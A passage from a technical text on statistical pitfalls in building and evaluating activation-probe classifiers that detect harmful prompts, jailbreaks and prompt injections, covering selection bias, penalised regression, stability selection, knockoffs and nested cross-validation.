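A fixed ratio ignores how strong the signal is, and a slightly longer calculation takes it into account. Let $L$ be twice the gain in log-likelihood when a logistic regression replaces a model that gives every prompt the same probability. A useless coefficient still raises $L$ by about 1 on average, because it fits some of the noise. With $p$ coefficients, then, about $p$ of the total is noise. To be reliable on new prompts, the model's predictions need shrinking towards the average by a factor of roughly

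$$S \approx 1 - \frac{p}{L}$$

For $S$ to be at least 0.9, $L$ must be at least $10p$. On XSTest's 450 prompts, a perfect classifier would reach $L = 618$. A classifier with half that $L$ supports about 30 coefficients, and one with a tenth of it supports six.

In both calculations, $p$ has to include every coefficient the team considered, including those it dropped after seeing the data. A classifier built on the five best of 16,384 SAE features therefore counts as 16,384 coefficients and would need about 246,000 harmful prompts under the rule of 15. Both calculations also assume no penalty on the weights. A penalty lowers the effective number of coefficients, which is the main reason probes with thousands of weights can work with a few hundred prompts.

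The team can also work out how many finished probes its validation set can compare. Suppose it will accept an average excess of 0.02 in the winner's validation AUC, and its probes are independent with true AUCs near 0.90. With 50 validation prompts of each kind, it can compare only two probes. With 400 of each, it can compare about 16, so the 20 in the sample plan slightly exceed the limit. With 1,000 of each, the limit is more than 200. The limit rises quickly because the excess grows slowly as more probes are compared. It is higher still if the probes are correlated.

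### Ways to avoid choosing

A team can avoid some choices by using all the options at once. The default probe in Cunningham and colleagues joins the activations from every layer into one list, so nobody has to pick a layer. In their tests, this probe missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and probes on fewer layers did consistently worse.

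Such a probe still takes little compute to run, but for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it has 188,416 weights to train, so it suits a company with a large collection of labelled conversations better than a team with 450 prompts.

A team can also adopt a conventional default. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), then tested them on datasets left out of training. For Llama-3.1-8B, he reports results from layer 31 as the "principled default" because it is the final layer and earlier probing work commonly used it. Its accuracy, weighted by dataset size, was 81.8%. He also reports layer 27's score of 82.3%.

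On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the last layer scored 82.5% and layer 50 scored 83.0%, so the default scored half a point lower on both models. Even that difference is doubtful. On the smaller model, layer 27 scored 12.6 points higher than the last layer on a set of email attacks but 6.0 points lower on a set of attempts to extract a password, so a different mix of datasets could have reversed the order.

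Fomin had already compared the layers when he reported the default, so his result is better evidence of how much performance a default loses than of how well a choice made before seeing the results would do. For the other models, he picked the layer and token position with the best overall score on the left-out datasets.

A team can choose SAE features by their written descriptions, which people or language models produce after looking at the text on which each feature is most active. A biologist could read the descriptions and pick ten features related to pathogens, toxins or laboratory methods, without seeing any labelled prompts. The choice would then be independent of the noise in the labels, however many features the dictionary contains. Only ten weights would remain to train, which is within the limit of 13 that XSTest allows.

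Features chosen in advance may perform poorly. A description can be wrong, and even a feature accurately described as "virology" may be just as active on a student's homework as on a dangerous request. If the biologist sees a low score and picks another ten features, the selection bias returns.

### What a fixed choice can cost

The main objection to fixing a single candidate is that we can rarely tell from theory which one will be best. Fomin's default lost only half a point, but he could have chosen a much worse layer. At the same token position, layer 25 scored 74.2%, layer 23 scored 71.9% and layer 19 scored 71.6%. Most of the loss came from BIPIA, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. Accuracy on BIPIA was 63% at layer 31, 14% at layer 25 and 7% at layer 19. A team that had fixed layer 19 in advance would have reported a score that wasn't inflated, but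 its probe would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

Borrowing a layer from earlier work is also unreliable. For the same Llama-3.1-8B, Tsatsos's cross-validation on XSTest chose layers between 12 and 23. He averaged over several tokens and had a different task, so the two results don't conflict, but neither study's choice of layer would have been a good guide for the other. Architectures also differ in performance, and theory is no more help in choosing among them than in choosing a layer.

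A team can avoid most of this objection by fixing the selection rule in advance instead of the candidate. In the earlier example of 20 probes of varying quality, a team that fixes one probe blindly can expect a true AUC of 0.80. A team that fixes the rule "take the highest validation score" can expect about 0.86, and can fairly estimate the chosen probe's true AUC on a fresh test set. However, it has to set aside data for validation.

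A fixed rule still can't use an idea someone has while reading the probe's mistakes. Gelman and Loken say preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their own projects, because they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses ahead of time. Harrell likewise writes in his notes that letting the data guide the analysis is almost as dangerous as not doing so, which implies that ignoring the data is slightly worse.

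Where new data are easy to get, Gelman and Loken suggest instead exploring one dataset freely and then running a second study with a preregistered plan. In one case they describe, Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, statistically significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Before publishing, the three researchers collected a large new sample and repeated the analysis under a fixed plan. They estimated that the repeat had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but they found no significant link (p = 0.59). A probe team could similarly explore one collection of prompts, write its plan, and then commission a second collection to test it.

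### Does preregistration work in machine learning?

Arithmetic shows that an independent choice has no selection bias, but there is little evidence on whether preregistration makes machine-learning researchers report less inflated scores. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their preregistration form in 90-minute sessions, each building a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to a choice before training. One student preregistered filling in missing values with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept to the plan.

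The six students heard an explanation of the method and used it for an hour. In interviews immediately afterwards, five saw benefits. But when asked what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected, three described going back to the test data, such as by changing the settings and testing again. Two of the three thought they should be able to keep updating their preregistration as they went.

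The study had no comparison group and didn't measure how far anyone's score exceeded true performance. It suggests that the form makes people notice choices they would otherwise make without thinking, and that some people will still reuse the test set.

Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to help most where new data are hard to get. When a deployed model receives new data every day, they think its developers will eventually discover any overfitting. This is only partly true for a safety classifier. Users complain about false alarms, but someone whose harmful request got through has no reason to report it, so an inflated detection rate could go unnoticed for a long time.

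## The case for keeping the whole pool and penalising it

A team that fixes one probe in advance avoids selection bias by ignoring its data on the other candidates. Penalised selection uses those data by fitting all the candidate features at once. A feature gets a large weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty on that weight.

People who favour this approach object mainly that picking features is abrupt. Suppose a team keeps every feature whose correlation with the harmful label is above 0.20. The team gives a feature at 0.21 its full weight and discards one at 0.19. With 450 prompts, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.05, so another sample of prompts could easily reverse the order of these two features.

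*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* describes studies that repeated the selection of predictors on many random resamples of the same patients. In small samples, the chosen predictors varied greatly from one resample to the next. In one of these studies, Altman and Andersen used stepwise selection, which adds or drops one predictor at a time, and found that confidence intervals for a patient's risk were markedly wider when they accounted for the selection.

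Penalties seem to work better than feature selection when data are scarce. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2016), in *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction*, compared methods on a prediction problem modelled on 128 patients with penile cancer, with as few as three events per predictor. Backwards elimination, which starts with every predictor and drops the weakest one at a time, overfitted about as badly as a model with no selection and no penalty. All the penalised methods gave better-calibrated risks, and the least accurate of them were mostly the ones that kept the fewest predictors.

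### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that maximise the log-likelihood $\ell(w,b)$, the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true labels. The three common penalised versions maximise one of these instead:

$$\text{ridge (L2):}\quad \ell(w,b) - \lambda\sum_j w_j^2$$

$$\text{lasso (L1):}\quad \ell(w,b) - \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

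$$\text{elastic net:}\quad \ell(w,b) - \lambda\sum_j \left[\alpha|w_j| + (1-\alpha)w_j^2\right]$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ is zero for an ordinary fit, and larger values shrink the weights more. In the elastic net, $\alpha$ sets the mix of the two penalties. Some software uses $C$ instead of $\lambda$. $C$ is proportional to $1/\lambda$, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty.

The difference between these penalties is easiest to see in linear regression with uncorrelated features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If $c$ is a feature's correlation with the label (also scaled), the unpenalised weight is $c$, and the lasso picks the weight that minimises

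$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-c)^2 + \lambda|w|$$

For positive $w$, the slope of this expression is $w - c + \lambda$, which is zero at $w = c - \lambda$. If $c$ is positive but smaller than $\lambda$, the expression rises in both directions from zero, so the best weight is exactly zero. The same reasoning works for negative correlations, and the result is called soft thresholding:

$$w = \text{sign}(c)\,\max(|c|-\lambda,\,0)$$

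Ridge replaces $\lambda|w|$ with $\lambda w^2$ and gives $w = c/(1+2\lambda)$, so it shrinks every weight by the same proportion and sets none to zero. The table shows the results of applying both penalties and a plain cutoff to five invented features.

| Feature | Correlation | Cutoff at 0.20 | Lasso, λ = 0.20 | Ridge, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.130 |
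| C | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| D | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| E | −0.06 | 0 | 0 | −0.030 |

If a new sample swaps the correlations of C and D, the cutoff changes each of their weights by 0.21, while the lasso and ridge change them by only 0.01. But both penalties also halve A's weight, which probably should be larger.

Logistic regression has no formula this simple, but common algorithms for fitting the lasso apply the same soft-thresholding step to one weight after another until the weights stop changing.

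### What happens to near-duplicates

Large pools are full of features that measure almost the same thing, such as two SAE features that both respond to text about viruses. Suppose features A and B have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with the label. Linear regression then gives these weights:

| Penalty | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | −0.25 |
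| Lasso, λ = 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Both penalties together (elastic net) | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Without a penalty, B gets a negative weight even though it is associated with harmful prompts. The case where A and B are exact copies shows why the penalties differ. Only the sum of their weights then affects the fit. If that sum is 0.4, the lasso penalty is the same however the weight is split between A and B. The ridge penalty is proportional to 0.4² = 0.16 if one feature has all the weight, and to 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if the weight is split equally, so ridge splits it equally.

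When two features are near-copies, chance differences in the sample decide which one the lasso keeps. If A and B are equally good, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.02 between their correlations on 100 prompts, and B would have the higher correlation in half of all samples. In those samples, the lasso would often drop A and keep B. The classifier's scores would hardly change, but a team that had told reviewers its classifier "uses feature A" would have to change that description. The elastic net keeps both features and can still set weak ones to zero.

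### How a penalty limits complexity

Ridge keeps every weight, yet it can prevent a probe with 4,096 weights from behaving as though it had 4,096 free coefficients. In linear regression, the effective number of coefficients is

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k}{v_k + 2\lambda}$$

where $v_k$ is the variance of the activations along the $k$-th of the perpendicular directions in which the training prompts vary. A direction with a large variance counts as almost one coefficient, and a direction with a small variance counts as almost none. With 450 prompts there are at most 449 such directions. If 20 of them have variance 10 and the rest have variance 0.1, then $\lambda = 0.5$ gives about 57 effective coefficients and $\lambda = 2$ gives about 25. That is below the limit of about 30 calculated earlier for a good classifier on XSTest.

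Ridge therefore favours the directions in which prompts differ most, which may have nothing to do with harm. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models studied. On four text classification tasks, probes that used only this direction averaged 38% to 40% accuracy, compared with 79% to 86% for probes on the full activations.

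The scale of a feature also affects how heavily it is penalised, because a feature with small values needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Developers usually standardise features first, by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

### Capping the number of features

A team can also limit the number of features directly. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) let each probe use at most $k$ neurons (individual units inside a layer of a language model). They did this to learn which neurons respond to properties such as the language of a text or the part of speech of a word.

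Testing every set of $k$ neurons is impossible for all but the smallest $k$, so earlier researchers ranked neurons one at a time and kept the top $k$. They ranked each neuron by the difference in its average activation between the two classes, by its mutual information with the label (how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label), or by the size of its weight in a lasso probe.

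Gurnee and colleagues added two methods. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, retrains, and repeats until $k$ are left. Optimal sparse probing filters the neurons first, then uses an algorithm that can prove no other set of $k$ remaining neurons fits the training data better, although this is practical only for small $k$. Because the search covers so many sets, the performance of the chosen set on the training data is likely to look too good. Gurnee and colleagues reported performance on a held-out test set.

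### Choosing the penalty strength

Developers usually choose the penalty strength $\lambda$ by cross-validation, taking the value with the lowest average loss on the held-out folds. The one-standard-error rule instead takes the strongest penalty whose average loss is within one standard error of the lowest.

Suppose the average losses at penalty strengths 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 are 0.52, 0.46, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.53, and the standard error of the lowest is 0.02. The ordinary rule picks 1, which has the lowest loss. The one-standard-error rule picks 10, the strongest penalty with a loss of at most 0.47. The data cannot reliably distinguish the two, and the stronger penalty gives a simpler classifier.

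Neither rule tests whether a feature is relevant. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) took data on 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2. They kept six genes intact and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples, which removed any real connection between those genes and vitamin production. A lasso with its penalty chosen by cross-validation still selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

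### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed a way to limit such false selections, which works with the lasso or almost any other selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the prompts, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on that half, starting with a very strong penalty and weakening it until $q$ features have entered.
3. Repeat both steps about 100 times with new random halves.
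4. For each feature, calculate the share of halves in which the lasso selected it.
5. Keep the features whose share is at least $\pi$, usually somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9.

If $p$ is the number of features in the pool and $V$ is the number of useless features that survive, then on average

$$E[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

To derive the bound, suppose all useless features are equally likely to be selected and the lasso does no worse than random guessing. The chance that it selects a particular useless feature when fitted to one half of the prompts is at most $q/p$. The other half contains different prompts, so the chance that it selects the feature in both halves is at most $(q/p)^2$.

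The random halves can be treated as coming in such pairs. If the lasso selects a feature in 90% of the halves, the feature is missing from one or both halves in at most 20% of the pairs, so it appears in both halves of at least 80%. In general, a feature selected in a share $\pi$ of the halves appears in both halves of at least $2\pi-1$ of the pairs. For a useless feature, the share of pairs in which both halves select it averages at most $(q/p)^2$, so by Markov's inequality that share reaches $2\pi-1$ with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$. There are at most $p$ useless features, and multiplying by $p$ gives the bound.

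For a pool of 131,072 SAE features, with $q = 300$ and $\pi = 0.9$, the bound is 90,000 / (0.8 × 131,072), or about 0.86. The team can expect less than one useless feature in its final set, however many features survive. Lowering $\pi$ to 0.6 raises the bound to 3.4. Each lasso is fitted to half the prompts and can generally select no more features than the prompts it is fitted to, so $q = 300$ requires at least 600 prompts. With $q = 100$, which is possible with 450 prompts, the bound at $\pi = 0.9$ falls to about 0.1.

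A small $q$ can also exclude useful features. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making $q$ large enough that every feature with a real signal could be selected.

On the shuffled gene data, selection shares clearly distinguished at least four of the six intact genes, compared with three for an ordinary lasso fit. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann then randomly varied each gene's penalty between runs, all six ranked above every shuffled gene. They estimated that running 100 half-samples takes about three times as much computation as tenfold cross-validation.

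SAE features are unlikely to satisfy the assumption behind the bound. Some are active on a large share of prompts and others on almost none, so the lasso won't select all the useless ones equally often. It is more likely to select a useless feature that is correlated with a useful one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that nothing guarantees the assumption for real data, though they report that the bound worked well in their examples.

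Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the assumption by using both halves of each random split and changing the bound to count surviving features that the lasso would rarely select from a random half of the data. In one of their examples, with 1,000 features, $q = 50$ and a cutoff of 0.6, the procedure keeps on average at most a quarter as many of these rarely selected features as a single run would.

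A rarely selected feature is not necessarily useless. Frequent selection doesn't guarantee that a feature is useful either. If all the harmful prompts came from one contractor who always began with "please", a feature that detects "please" would be selected in nearly every half of the data. It would count as stable under either bound but would be useless for detecting harmful prompts from anyone else.

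Near-duplicates can cause the opposite error. If the lasso picks feature A in half of the runs and its near-duplicate B in the other half, neither reaches the 0.9 cutoff, and the team drops both. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest also counting how often at least one member of a related group is selected, which would keep the pair.

### Knockoffs and selective inference

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) describes a method that controls the share of false selections rather than their number. For each feature, the analyst builds a fake copy, called a knockoff, without looking at the labels. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original. The analyst then fits a lasso to the originals and knockoffs together and records how far each original's weight exceeds its knockoff's.

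A useless feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of knockoffs that outscore their originals by at least a given margin is therefore a fair estimate of how many useless originals outscore their knockoffs by at least that margin. If 40 originals and three knockoffs do so, the estimated share of false selections is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%, where adding 1 makes the guarantee exact. The analyst uses the smallest margin that keeps this estimate below the chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, the analyst can expect at most about ten of 100 selected features to be false.

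The original method applies to linear models with at least as many observations as features, which rules out most pools of activations or SAE features. *Controlling the false discovery rate in high-dimensional linear models using model-X knockoffs* (2025) uses a later version that allows more features than observations but requires knowing the features' joint distribution. A probe team could estimate this distribution from unlabelled prompts, which are easy to collect, but estimating it well for 131,072 mostly inactive features would be difficult.

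Selective inference corrects the p-values and confidence intervals computed after selection, without changing the selection itself. For example, suppose a team reports a feature only if its test statistic exceeds 2, and one feature scores 2.3. The usual one-sided p-value is 0.011. But a useless feature that exceeds 2 has a 47% chance (0.0107/0.0228) of also exceeding 2.3, so there is little evidence that this feature is useful. The same idea works for the lasso, where the calculation conditions on the whole set of selected features. This conditioning guarantees that p-values and intervals keep their stated error rates after that particular selection, but the intervals are often very wide.

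### Scoring a penalised classifier

These methods control which features enter a classifier, how large their weights become, or what a team may claim about each one. None of them removes the bias in a score computed on the same prompts the team used for selection. In the earlier example, ten useless features chosen from 480 had a combined AUC of 0.86 on the prompts used to choose them. Halving all ten weights would halve every prompt's total and leave the prompts in the same order, so the AUC would still be 0.86.

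The lasso shrinks small weights more than large ones, but it has the same problem. Suppose there are 16,384 independent, useless features and 450 prompts, half of them harmful. If we soft-threshold each feature's correlation with the label at $\lambda = 0.14$, about 49 features survive by luck, with weights averaging 0.013 in absolute value. Their weighted sum has an AUC of about 0.89 on those 450 prompts, but it would have an AUC of 0.5 on new ones.

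Stability selection would probably return no features from such data, which is a useful warning. With real features in the pool it returns some, but it selects them partly because they did well on these prompts, and the team then fits their weights to the same prompts. The team therefore needs to score the classifier on prompts it used for neither selection nor fitting.

If that score comes from cross-validation, the team must repeat every step that learns from data inside each fold: the filter, the standardisation, the choice of penalty, and stability selection or knockoffs if it uses them. Standardising on all the prompts usually distorts the score much less than filtering on them, because it leaks only means and standard deviations, but standardising inside each fold takes almost no extra effort.

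Delisle and Tan give a good example of the procedure. They trained logistic regression classifiers on SAE features to classify film and product reviews, news stories and expressions of emotion. For each task they drew up to 2,000 training examples and 500 test examples per class, and removed any test text that also appeared in the training data. They ranked features by mutual information with the label, kept the top 1, 20 or 100, and tried six penalty strengths.

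They chose the penalty strength by fivefold cross-validation on the training examples, selecting and standardising the features afresh on the training part of each fold. They then refitted the classifier on all the training examples at that strength and scored it once on the test examples. They also published the results for all three feature counts, so readers can judge whether 20 did well only by chance.

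For their main results, they trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds and ranked the features by how much removing each one worsened the language model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They traced this to the single dominant direction, which each SAE rebuilds from a different set of features. The ranking measures importance to the language model, so features chosen to predict a label may well be more reproducible. But stability selection resamples the prompts and keeps the SAE fixed, so it cannot detect that a feature selected in every half of the prompts might not exist in an SAE trained with a different seed.

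### When the penalty itself is unstable

The best argument against relying on penalties is that the team has to estimate how strong they should be from the same small dataset it uses to fit the model. In *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) simulated 500 datasets at each of ten sizes, from 100 to 1,000 people, with 20 predictors, 15 of them noise. They fitted ridge, lasso and elastic net models, chose the penalties by fivefold cross-validation, and tested every model on 5,000 new people.

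They judged the models mainly by the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are too close to the average. In the smallest datasets, some methods gave slopes from about 0 to 5. In large datasets, most slopes were between about 0.8 and 1.2. Riley and colleagues conclude that penalties are least reliable in small datasets, where they are most needed.

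*Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, 2020) had already reported the same pattern in 60 simulated scenarios. Penalties improved the slope on average but often made it vary more from one dataset to the next. The shrinkage a method applied was typically negatively correlated with the shrinkage the dataset needed.

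The simplest shrinkage method, which multiplies every weight by the factor $S = 1 - p/L$ from the earlier sample-size calculation, suggests why. With five coefficients, $L = 10$ gives a factor of 0.50 and $L = 20$ gives 0.75. If luck makes the predictors look stronger than they are, $L$ rises and the method shrinks the weights less, even though they are more exaggerated and need more shrinking.

Van Calster and colleagues also describe a real case that counts against penalties. Researchers had built a model to diagnose ovarian cancer using data with only 191 malignant cases. They considered 52 coefficients and used the data to select 12 predictors. On new patients, the model's calibration slope was 1.09, so its risks were, if anything, slightly too cautious. Shrinkage would have moved the slope to 1.22, further from the ideal of 1. The test included only 75 malignant cases, and one model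 proves little, but the example shows that a penalty can make a particular classifier worse.

One can accept all this and still recommend penalties. Riley and colleagues agree that penalties improve predictions on average. They say that with an adequate sample, any of the methods they studied should beat an unpenalised model, unless the dataset is so large and the fit so good that shrinkage hardly matters. For small samples, they found that repeating the cross-validation on 200 random resamples and taking the median penalty partly helped, by making ridge more stable.

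Calibration also matters less for many safety classifiers than for a doctor telling a patient their risk. Doubling all the log-odds leaves the prompts in the same order, and an alarm threshold set on separate benign prompts accounts for the change in scale. However, a badly chosen ridge or lasso penalty can change the order too. Van Calster and colleagues found that the AUC also varied widely between samples, with or without a penalty. Ridge methods had the highest average AUC when predictors were correlated, as activations are.

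Probe teams can seldom leave out the penalty, because an unpenalised probe's weights grow without limit once it separates its training prompts perfectly. The practical choice is between penalising all the activations and using far fewer of them. Both groups of researchers studied models with 20 predictors or fewer, so their results are little help in deciding which is better for a probe. Their advice to collect an adequate sample is also hard to apply here. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points out that recent sample-size guidelines were not designed for the variable selection and shrinkage that such large pools require.

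When a dataset is too small, Van Calster and colleagues recommend gathering more data, cutting the number of predictors in advance, or not building the model at all. Harrell, who advises choosing predictors in advance, as noted earlier, also has his own version of penalised regression, which Van Calster and colleagues tested. A team could both choose predictors in advance and penalise them by having a biologist select 200 SAE features from their descriptions and then fitting all 200 with a ridge penalty.

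A penalty can also remove the need for some choices beyond individual features. A team could join the activations from all 32 layers, three token positions and three pooling methods into one list of 32 × 3 × 3 × 4,096 = 1,179,648 entries, and use ridge to divide the weight among them. But shrinking weights cannot average a linear probe with a neural network, set an alarm threshold or determine which prompts count as harmful. A team that tries three architectures, each with a well-chosen penalty, still has to pick one of them by its score.

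## The case for searching widely and testing once

People who favour a wide search agree that the winner's validation score is too high, so they publish only the winner's score on an untouched test set.

The argument takes one step. Write candidate $i$'s test score as $\theta_i + \eta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is its true performance and $\eta_i$ is the noise from the particular test prompts. Let $j$ be the candidate that the search picks. If the test prompts played no part in the search, their noise is independent of the choice, so

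$$E[\theta_j + \eta_j \mid j = i] = \theta_i$$

This equation doesn't depend on the size of the pool or how the team searched it. The team could have tried 20 candidates or 20 million, by hand or with a program, with or without a plan. It doesn't have to count its candidates or estimate how correlated they are.

A wider search also tends to find a better classifier. In the earlier example of 20 probes whose true AUCs averaged 0.80, the top scorer had a true AUC of about 0.86. By the same arithmetic, the top scorer among 480 such probes would have a true AUC of about 0.89. Its validation score would be badly inflated, at close to 0.99, but its test score would be unbiased. The team can also add architectures it invents after reading its probe's mistakes, which a rule fixed in advance would not allow.

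### The three-way split

In full, the procedure is as follows:

1. Before training anything, divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets. Keep near-duplicates, and all of one writer's prompts, in the same set.
2. Train candidates on the training set.
3. Compare them on the validation set. Change anything and go back to step 2 as often as seems useful.
4. Settle every remaining choice, including the alarm threshold. If data are scarce, retrain the winner on the training and validation sets together.
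5. Score that one classifier on the test set and report the result, whatever it is.

The main drawback is how much data this takes. The test score is unbiased but still noisy, and a small test set may not distinguish a good probe from a mediocre one. For a probe with a true AUC of 0.90, reducing the standard error from 0.03 to about 0.01 takes 400 harmful and 400 benign test prompts. A team with 450 prompts in total can't do that, and every prompt it moves into the test set leaves one fewer for training and choosing.

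### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation eases this shortage, because every prompt gets a turn in the test set. Its steps are:

1. Divide the prompts into $K$ outer parts.
2. Set one part aside.
3. Run the whole search on the other $K-1$ parts, using an inner cross-validation to compare the candidates.
4. Train the winner on all $K-1$ parts.
5. Score it on the part set aside in step 2.
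6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each outer part and average the $K$ scores.
7. Run the search once more on all the prompts to produce the classifier for actual use.

The average in step 6, the nested score, estimates how well this search performs on average when run on a dataset slightly smaller than the full one. It isn't the score of the classifier in step 7, because each outer round may pick a different layer, architecture or penalty, just as Tsatsos's rounds on XSTest picked different layers. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis, 2018) explains that cross-validation scores the learning method and not the model it returns.

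That is the right quantity for a researcher comparing methods, but a company about to deploy one particular probe would prefer a score for that probe. If its final run happened to pick a poor layer, the company could detect this with a three-way split but not from the nested score.

Nested cross-validation also takes a lot of computation. With $C$ candidates and $K$ parts, the inner loops and final run train $K^2C + K + 1$ models. For the 43,200 probes counted earlier and ten parts, that is 4,320,011 models, compared with 432,001 for ordinary cross-validation followed by one final fit.

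Varma and Simon (2006) showed the benefit of this extra work in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features of pure noise. One classifier shrank each class's average profile towards the overall average, then assigned each sample to the class with the nearer average. Its only setting was the amount of shrinkage, and they kept the value with the lowest tenfold cross-validation error.

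The true error was 50%, but these lowest errors averaged 37.8% and were below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. For a support vector machine with two settings, the average was 41.7%. Varma and Simon repeated its feature selection in every round, so tuning alone made its error look too low. Tuning lowered the apparent error much less for the logistic regression that Vabalas and colleagues tested. The difference probably arises because the amount of shrinkage also determines how many of the 6,000 features the classifier uses, so changing it produces quite different classifiers.

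Nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2% for the first classifier, which is slightly too high. A likely cause is that Varma and Simon set aside one sample at a time, which leaves that sample's class in the minority in the training data and biases the classifier against that class. Their own explanation, that the classifier was trained on 39 samples instead of 40, is less likely because an extra sample can't help when there is nothing to learn. In an extreme example from Tsamardinos and colleagues, with 50 samples per class, a classifier that always predicts the majority class would get every left-out sample wrong. They recommend setting aside larger parts with the same mix of classes as the full dataset.

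### When tuning outweighs the choice of algorithm

Datasets of pure noise exaggerate the problem, because no candidate is really better than another. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured it on 13 public benchmarks, using a classifier with only two settings to tune. They compared tuning once on all the data before cross-validation with tuning again in each round. Tuning on all the data gave a lower estimated error on every benchmark.

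To judge whether the difference matters, they also compared three algorithms under a sound protocol. The table shows results for five of the 13 benchmarks, with the last two columns in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Error, tuned on all data | Error, tuned in each round | Understatement | Gap between best and worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26.3% | 27.5% | 1.19 | 0.22 |
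| Thyroid | 3.7% | 4.3% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Heart | 16.3% | 16.6% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Waveform | 9.6% | 9.8% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Twonorm | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.02 | 0.21 |

On the breast cancer data, careless tuning lowered the apparent error by more than five times the difference between the algorithms. A researcher who tuned a new method this way and compared it with properly tuned methods could easily report an improvement that didn't exist.

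Cawley and Talbot deliberately produced a result of this kind. Many earlier papers had used a shortcut on these benchmarks, tuning on only the first five of 100 random splits and then applying the median settings to all 100. Under the sound protocol, the three algorithms were practically tied. When Cawley and Talbot used the shortcut for just one of them, it scored significantly better than the other two. Using the shortcut for every algorithm would also be unsafe, because it gives the biggest boost to those with the least reliable tuning.

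Their experiments also count against searching widely. They compared a classifier with one width setting for all features to a version with a separate width for each feature. The second version can imitate the first by making all its widths equal, so its best possible performance is at least as good. On the heart data, which has 13 features, the version with separate widths did better on the cross-validation criterion used for tuning (37.0 against 42.6; lower is better), but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the single-width version. The single-width version had significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks, and the version with separate widths on only one.

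A test set would have given a fair score for the flexible classifier without showing the team that a narrower search would have found a better one. So a wide search can't bias the score on an untouched test set, but it can make the chosen classifier worse by fitting noise in the validation data.

More validation data reduces the risk of choosing poor settings. In a simulation, Cawley and Talbot chose settings on 100 different validation sets of 64 examples, and some of the resulting classifiers badly underfitted or overfitted. With 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones. A team can also include simple candidates and choose them when scores are close, which is how the one-standard-error rule is used to set penalties.

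### Correcting the winner's score

A team that can't afford nested cross-validation can estimate the bias in its winner's score and remove it. Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a method that trains no extra models:

1. Cross-validate every candidate in the usual way, and record its prediction for each prompt from the round in which that prompt was left out. This gives a table with one row per prompt and one column per candidate.
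2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement. Some rows come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
3. Find the candidate that does best on the drawn rows.
4. Score that candidate on the rows that didn't come up.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and average the scores.

Each repetition selects the best candidate on one group of prompts and scores it on a different group, much like using validation and test sets. The average score estimates the performance of the selection rule without the upward bias of choosing the luckiest candidate. The middle 95% of the scores gives a confidence interval. In the paper's experiments, this correction was about as accurate as nested cross-validation. It also works with a single validation set instead of cross-validation.

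Tibshirani and Tibshirani proposed an even simpler correction in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009). For each fold, they calculate how much higher the overall winner's error is than the lowest error of any candidate. They then add the average of these differences to the winner's overall error. The correction works poorly when folds are small. With one prompt per fold, some candidate will nearly always classify it correctly, so the correction doubles the winner's error. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that an error of 70% could be corrected to 140%.

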